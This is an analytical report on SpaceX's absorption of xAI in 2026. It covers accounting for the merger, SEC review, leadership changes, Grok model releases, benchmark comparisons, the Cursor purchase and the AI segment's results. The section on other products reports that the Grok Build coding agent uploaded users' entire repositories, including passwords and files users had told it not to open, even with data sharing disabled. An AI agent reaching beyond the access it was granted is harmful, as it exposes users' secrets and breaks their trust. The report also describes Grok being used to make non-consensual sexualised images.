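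But Musk already controlled all three companies through his majority of the votes. Accountants treat a merger of companies under the same control as a reorganisation within one group. SpaceX therefore carried over xAI's assets at their old book values when it recast its past accounts to include xAI. "No new goodwill or other intangible assets have been recorded," SpaceX wrote. The $250 billion price determined how many shares xAI's owners received, but SpaceX did not record it as an asset that it could later write down.

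The whole group had $11.8 billion of older goodwill at the end of 2025, much of it probably from Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. The AI segment had also spent about $26.5 billion on equipment and buildings from the start of 2023 to March 2026. Adding the goodwill and about $1.5 billion of other intangible assets gives the segment a rough book value of $40 billion before depreciation. If $250 billion was a fair price in February, xAI and X would have had to lose around four-fifths of their value before SpaceX needed to write off any goodwill.

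The departures were serious, but hardly serious enough to require a write-down of goodwill. A write-down could be more likely if SpaceX tests X separately, since X was worth much less than xAI and may carry most of the goodwill. But the co-founders built Grok, so their exits are weak evidence that X lost value. The equipment was also fairly safe from a write-down, because Anthropic had just agreed to rent part of it.

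The audit report is consistent with this. PricewaterhouseCoopers identified only one matter in the 2025 accounts as especially hard to judge, the cost estimates for long launch and satellite contracts. It did not mention xAI's goodwill in that part of the report.

The AI segment has almost certainly had a large write-down before. SpaceX's restated accounts include a charge of nearly $3.8 billion in 2023 for intangible assets other than goodwill, and the segment lost about $4 billion that year. Musk dropped the Twitter name in July 2023, and the most likely explanation for the charge is that the old brand had lost most of its value.

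So SOC was probably wrong to suspect that SpaceX had avoided a write-down, although SpaceX could have settled the question with a sentence or two. When a company overpays in an ordinary purchase, it eventually has to write down goodwill, and shareholders can see that the price was too high. SpaceX's owners gave up a fifth of the combined company for xAI, but because SpaceX booked the merger at old values, they will never see a write-down that shows whether they gave up too much.

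### What the SEC asked

SOC said it was waiting to see whether the SEC's staff had asked SpaceX about impairment. The SEC published its correspondence with the company on 13 July. Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026) found in *Post-mortem* that the review took four rounds and that the first letter, dated 24 April, contained 56 comments. In a recent sample of 50 share sales, the average was 22 comments and the highest was 45. Complicated companies sometimes get more, as Alibaba did in 2014, when it received 86.

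The SEC's staff had examined the filing closely. They repeatedly asked about monthly user numbers, and their comments led SpaceX to change its risk factors and what it disclosed about how long its equipment would last. Usvyatsky and McKenna also discuss whether SpaceX should have given more detail about the AI segment. They don't list impairment among the main topics, but their list is far from complete, since the first letter alone contained 56 comments.

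Shareholders who think SpaceX misled them have fewer options than usual. SpaceX's bylaws require arbitration for some disputes. Shareholders can sue the directors on the company's behalf only if they hold at least 3% of the shares, alone or as a group. At the valuation in the share sale, 3% was worth about $53 billion.

### The safety groups' letter

While SpaceX prepared its filing, two former OpenAI employees and several AI safety nonprofits, including Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, published an open letter to investors. They warned of "unpriced risks" at xAI and argued that its poor safety record could become a problem for SpaceX's shareholders, according to a WIRED article that Encode posted on its website.

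The AI safety coalition asked whether SpaceX meant to keep "competing at the frontier of AI development" and, if so, whether it would adopt the safety and security practices that its competitors were converging on. JBizNews' *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks* quotes the coalition as saying that investors needed more information to price SpaceX's AI business reasonably.

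Such practices usually include testing a model before release to see whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, publishing the results, and protecting the model's parameters from theft. These steps take time and money, but a company that skips them may face lawsuits, lose cautious business customers or break new laws. California already requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans.

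xAI's reorganisation gave investors a further reason to ask. Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, left in February. None of the posts that Business Insider listed in April was for safety, although the list may not have covered every senior job.

SpaceX said in its S-1 that it was training Grok 5 and expected later models to grow towards several trillion parameters, so it clearly meant to keep competing with other AI developers. It was much vaguer about safety. In the risk factors, it wrote that it spent significant resources on developing and testing its AI but might not find every fault before harm occurred. It also listed the California law, a similar one in New York and the EU's AI Act as rules that could raise its costs. It did not describe the tests xAI runs or say who can stop a release.

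### Legal exposure from Grok's images

SpaceX was more specific about the sexualised images that people had made with Grok. It disclosed that regulators and law enforcement in the United States and abroad were investigating allegations that people had used its AI to create explicit images of others without their consent, and content showing children in sexualised contexts. It also faced proposed class actions.

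SpaceX acknowledged that some of the risk came from features it had designed. Grok's image generator has a "Spicy" mode and its voice feature has an "Unhinged" one. SpaceX said these modes gave users more flexibility and control but also increased the risk of exploitative imagery and regulatory action.

In its disclosures to investors, SpaceX named two official inquiries. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises how the AI segment handles personal data in Europe, opened a large inquiry in February 2026 into Grok's use of such data on X, including children's data. The US Federal Trade Commission was asking several companies, including xAI, how they had checked that their chatbots were safe as companions for children and teenagers.

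The merger may have raised the maximum fine xAI faces in the Irish inquiry. European data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and regulators can count the revenue of the whole corporate group. Based on 2025 figures, the limit would be about $130 million for the AI segment alone and about $750 million for SpaceX as a whole. xAI kept its own legal liabilities when SpaceX bought it, but a regulator can still use SpaceX's revenue to set the size of a fine.

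Even $750 million would be less than the AI segment lost in an average month at the start of 2026. Losing access to customers could hurt more. SpaceX said regulators had shut it out of certain markets before, and that Apple or Google could remove its apps from their stores if it broke their content rules.

People have also sued, or threatened to sue, over the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, alleging that xAI ran them without the required permits. SpaceX says it has since obtained the permits. If a court cancelled them or ordered the turbines to stop, Colossus II would lose power it needs to train Grok and to serve the customers who rent its chips.

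## May to December 2026: what the reorganised company released and who runs it

In early May 2026, about a month after Nicolls's new leaders took up their posts, xAI laid off ten more people and restructured the team that worked on Grok, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Meet With xAI Employees as Layoffs, Exits Mount*. The cut was small for a company with more than 1,200 staff, but some of the people building Grok were now working under their third structure in three months.

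On 6 May Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and that Grok and X would become the AI division of SpaceX. The Information's chart, updated the next day, showed more than 50 executives from the two companies together.

The restructuring was mostly a change in management, because SpaceX had owned xAI since February. xAI survived as a separate legal entity under new names, and by late October it was SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company based in Austin, Texas. SpaceX had a reason to keep a separate entity, since the February merger had left xAI's legal liabilities in the subsidiary.

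### Who runs it

The next known appointment came in June, when Jack Garabedian took over the human data team from Diego Pasini. The team's experts cover subjects "from finance to science", according to Bloomberg. Matt Monson had been in charge of data since April, so engineers from Starlink, neither of them known for AI research, now held two of the main jobs that determined what Grok learned from.

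The purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August, and Cursor became a wholly owned subsidiary. Its co-founder and chief executive, Michael Truell, is now chief product officer of the whole AI business. Nobody on the April list was in charge of coding on the product side, and Truell had built one of the most popular coding tools in the world, so he was an obvious choice. The appointment may have been a little awkward for Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who had left Cursor for xAI in March and been put in charge of xAI's main products.

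SpaceX paid for Cursor in shares, and the timing made the purchase more expensive. By 4 August, SpaceX's stock had fallen by roughly half from its June peak of $211, according to Fortune (2026). Paying $60 billion would have required about 284 million new shares at the peak price and about 570 million at half that price.

Nicolls was still president in early December, eight months after the memo, a fairly long time at a company where two finance chiefs had left after three and six months.

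It is unclear whether the other April leaders were still in their posts, including Devendra Chaplot in pre-training, Aman Madaan at the model factory, Aditya Gupta in post-training, Milich and Ginsberg. Even if Xuhui Jia and Yukun Zhu still ran image and video training, they would have had few people left to lead after November, when the company laid off most of the Grok Imagine team. Musk had also replaced several data centre leaders by then.

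This makes it hard to judge Nicolls's appointments individually. Grok 5 will be a fair test of Chaplot's work if he is still running pre-training, but not if he left in the summer, because somebody else would then have made many of the decisions.

### Two new names

xAI became SpaceXAI on 6 July, with a new logo. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, notes that this was five months after the merger.

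The second change followed President Trump's order on 29 September that federal agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. Five days later Musk posted that there would be no more AI and that SI was better. When a user on X asked whether SpaceXAI could become SpaceXSI, Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change", according to Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*. The company applied for the trademark the same day and had changed its website by 13 October.

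The new name is not a measure of Grok's capabilities. Trump's order gave an adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of superintelligence, and until then the term covered everything that met the existing definition of AI in US law.

Constantin reports that Musk and five other technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day of the order. The accord is a voluntary pledge for developers of the most advanced models to set up internal controls and outside audits. Before the share sale, AI safety groups had asked whether SpaceX would adopt the practices its competitors were converging on. Signing the accord partly answers their question, though a company that breaks the pledge risks little besides embarrassment.

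### Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7

The current model at the time of the April reorganisation was Grok 4.3, released that month. Three more followed between July and September.

| Model | Released | What is known of its training | The company's own comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 1.5 trillion parameters; tens of thousands of GB300s; Cursor data | "Opus-class" |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | – | Level with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 |
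| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | More Cursor data | – |
| Grok 5 | Not released by early December | Already in training in January | – |

Grok 4.5 is the best documented release. In June Musk announced that staff at SpaceX and Tesla were testing it privately. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* describes it as built on a base model called V9 and improved with coding data from Cursor. Musk said reinforcement learning was still making it better. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) calls it the first model SpaceXAI and Cursor trained together.

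Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026) reports that, at the public launch, the company said Grok 4.5 was its most intelligent model so far and was designed for coding and agents. The reinforcement learning covered hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly in software engineering. xAI had needed this kind of training in March, when Musk admitted that Grok was behind in coding.

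The new training software probably contributed little to Grok 4.5's base model. Musk said on 28 May that the software's first version was almost finished, and Grok 4.5 was already in private testing in June. Grok 4.5 was also much smaller than the models of 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters that Musk said Colossus II was training in April. SiliconANGLE still called Grok 4.5 the company's largest model in early August, so those larger models had not yet been released.

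Chaplot had been at xAI for about three months when the private test began, which is little time to plan and pre-train a model of this size. Gupta and Beibin Li, who led post-training, had more time to influence the model. Grok 4.5 is therefore better evidence of how the April changes affected post-training than of how they affected pre-training.

Grok 4.5 was cheap, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and $15 for Grok-3 in April 2025. Wheatley (2026) reported the low price under the headline *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*. A coding agent can read millions of tokens in an afternoon, so a lower price could tempt a business to try Grok even if it thought Claude was slightly better.

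Low prices are a sensible way to win customers from established rivals, and a company with plenty of chips may prefer low-paying customers to none. Low prices can also mean that buyers wouldn't pay as much for Grok as for Claude.

Musk said Grok 4.7 would come at least three weeks after Grok 4.6, and it took almost six. The list price per token stayed the same, but Grok 4.7 used more tokens to do the same tasks, so each task cost customers more.

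### Other products, and a leak of customers' code

The company was also selling Grok Build, a coding agent that programmers run from a command line. On 14 July, six days after Grok 4.5 came out, the researcher Tinh Dang reported that Grok Build was uploading users' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. The uploads included old versions of the code, passwords for other services and files that users had told the agent not to open. They occurred even when users had switched off the setting that let the company use their data to improve its models. Dang estimated that the tool had sent 27,800 times as much data as its task required.

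SpaceXAI stopped the uploads the same day, and Musk promised to delete the data. Two days later the company published Grok Build's source code so that outsiders could check what it did. The response was quick and sensible, but the company was trying to win business customers, who often care more about code privacy than a few points on a benchmark. It was also about to take over Cursor's records of the way many of them worked.

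SpaceXAI released a test version of Grok Bot on 11 August. Its agents share a cloud computer, sign into apps and websites, and message one another. The product was closer to Macrohard's old goal of fully emulating a company, though SpaceXAI described the agents more modestly as AI teammates.

In October the company combined X Premium, Grok and Cursor in one monthly subscription. This gives programmers who pay for Cursor a reason to try Grok, and it is one of the clearer benefits of owning all three. The US government became a larger customer, at least by number of users. In August the Pentagon added Grok to its internal AI platform, alongside ChatGPT. Civilian agencies can use Grok until March 2027 under an agreement priced at 42 cents, which will add little revenue.

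Hall (2026), in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, wrote that the company seemed to be repairing Grok's reputation, citing the Cursor purchase and Grok Bot. That view was reasonable in mid-August, because SpaceXAI had released two models in five weeks and launched a new kind of product, and was about to complete its largest acquisition.

### Did Grok catch up?

In March, Musk expected xAI to catch up in coding by mid-2026. xAI missed that date; its best public model at the end of June was still Grok 4.3.

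The size of the gap in April is uncertain, since Nicolls gave no figure when he called the company "clearly behind". SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, gives a rough measure. Grok Build had a score of 70.8% in mid-May 2026. Anthropic had reported 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, which would put xAI about a year behind. That may overstate the gap, because Grok Build's score may not reflect xAI's best work that spring. xAI had reported the same 70.8% for an older model, Grok Code Fast 1, in August 2025. Companies also run the test with different supporting software, which makes their scores harder to compare.

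OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The company reported that the model scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well an agent completes tasks on a command line, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower.

In July Musk called Grok 4.5 "Opus-class", which suggests a much smaller gap. If he meant Opus 4.7, Grok had matched a model at least 11 weeks old. He also said Grok was faster and cheaper. A month later the company said Grok 4.6 was level with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, two of its rivals' leading models. By the company's account, Grok caught up on 12 August, about six weeks late.

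SpaceXAI made those comparisons itself, and developers can usually find some tests on which a new model does well. Musk undermined the claim that same month by telling Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind. Both statements could be true if Grok 4.6 matched its rivals on selected benchmarks but did worse in everyday use. Still, Musk had good reason to tell his new employees that they were joining a leader, so I give his admission more weight than the launch claim.

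SpaceXSI's rivals then released newer models. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. SpaceXSI's newest model was still Grok 4.7.

Fable 5.2 came out 89 days after 12 August, when Grok 4.6 was claimed to have caught up. If that claim was right, the lag was about three months, or three to four points on Epoch's index, where the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Grok 4.7 may have closed some of that gap. If the claim was too generous, the gap was wider by a little over a point for each extra month.

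A gap of about three months in November is therefore close to the best case for the company, though it would still be smaller than the gap in the spring. Grok most likely gained on its rivals between April and August, then lost some of that ground in the autumn, when Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models and SpaceXSI did not. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra between April and November, while Grok 5 was in training the whole time.

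### OpenAI withholds its models from Cursor

On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX completed the Cursor purchase, OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, citing "our experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts".

Musk had disclosed part of that experience in late April, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. A developer might send a rival's model 100,000 programming problems, keep the solutions that work, and use them as examples in post-training. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write the solutions. Musk said that AI companies generally distilled one another's models.

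That may well be true, but OpenAI's terms forbid competitors from doing it. OpenAI also had a particular reason to worry about Cursor, whose records of programmers' work could include answers from OpenAI's models. Those records belonged to an OpenAI customer until August, when they passed to the company that made Grok.

OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because its own coding tool, Codex, competes with Cursor. Programmers who wanted OpenAI's models might have switched to Codex, but OpenAI would have lost the money Cursor paid it.

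The dispute exposed a weakness in the purchase. Cursor had grown by letting customers choose among models from several companies, and it now belonged to one of them. If other suppliers had followed OpenAI, Cursor would have had to rely on Grok and its own models, and customers who preferred Claude or GPT would have had less reason to stay.

OpenAI lifted the restriction on 2 December, which gave Cursor's customers their choice back. But they had learned that a supplier could withdraw it because of a quarrel with Musk.

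### The AI segment's results

SpaceX has reported two sets of quarterly results since the share sale. The table adds the first quarter for comparison.

| AI segment | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $0.8 billion | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$2.5 billion | −$1.26 billion | About $1 billion (estimate) |
| Capital spending | $7.7 billion | $15.8 billion | $16.4 billion |

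The AI segment's third-quarter profit is an estimate. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which the connectivity business contributed $2.37 billion, according to Gerut. That leaves $0.42 billion for rockets and AI together. If the rocket business lost about as much as it did in the second quarter, $542 million, the AI segment must have made nearly $1 billion.

SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion, more than nine times the $813 million of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). This was a turnaround for a segment that had lost $6.4 billion in 2025.

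Little of it can be credited to Grok with any confidence. In the second quarter, a buyer that SpaceX called "Customer B" provided 19.5% of the whole group's revenue, or about $1.5 billion. The Next Web thinks this was Anthropic. If so, Anthropic accounted for nearly all of the $1.6 billion that SpaceX earned from its new computing agreements that quarter.

Anthropic's full fee for the third quarter was $3.75 billion. If Grok, X and the segment's other business had stayed at their second-quarter level of $0.96 billion, about $2.85 billion of the segment's revenue would remain unexplained. Some came from Cursor, which SpaceX owned for the last seven weeks of the quarter, and some from other computing customers. Grok may have grown too, but its share can't be calculated from these totals.

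Analysts disagreed about the results. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) called the second quarter strong because SpaceX had beaten forecasts for revenue and profit, and noted that analysts had raised their estimates of future earnings. *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* (Peers) compared the 24-year-old company to a young start-up because it had burned $16 billion in cash on $7.8 billion of revenue. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) also focused on the cost.

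Both sides had a point. The AI segment spent more than $6 on equipment and buildings for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and just over $2 in the third, but this fast-improving ratio was about to worsen again. Finance chief Bret Johnsen told analysts on 20 October that the group's capital spending would roughly double in the fourth quarter, to between $35 billion and $40 billion (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). That would bring the 2026 total to between $83 billion and $88 billion, compared with the roughly $70 billion analysts had expected.

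Craig Moffett, a telecoms analyst, argued that spending on this scale needs customers outside the technology industry. EconoTimes adds that SpaceX did not disclose how much revenue came from such customers. This concern is serious for the computing business because Anthropic and Google are not committed for long. A hospital group or bank that built its work around Grok and Cursor would be slower to leave, but SpaceXSI would first have to persuade it to choose Grok over Claude.
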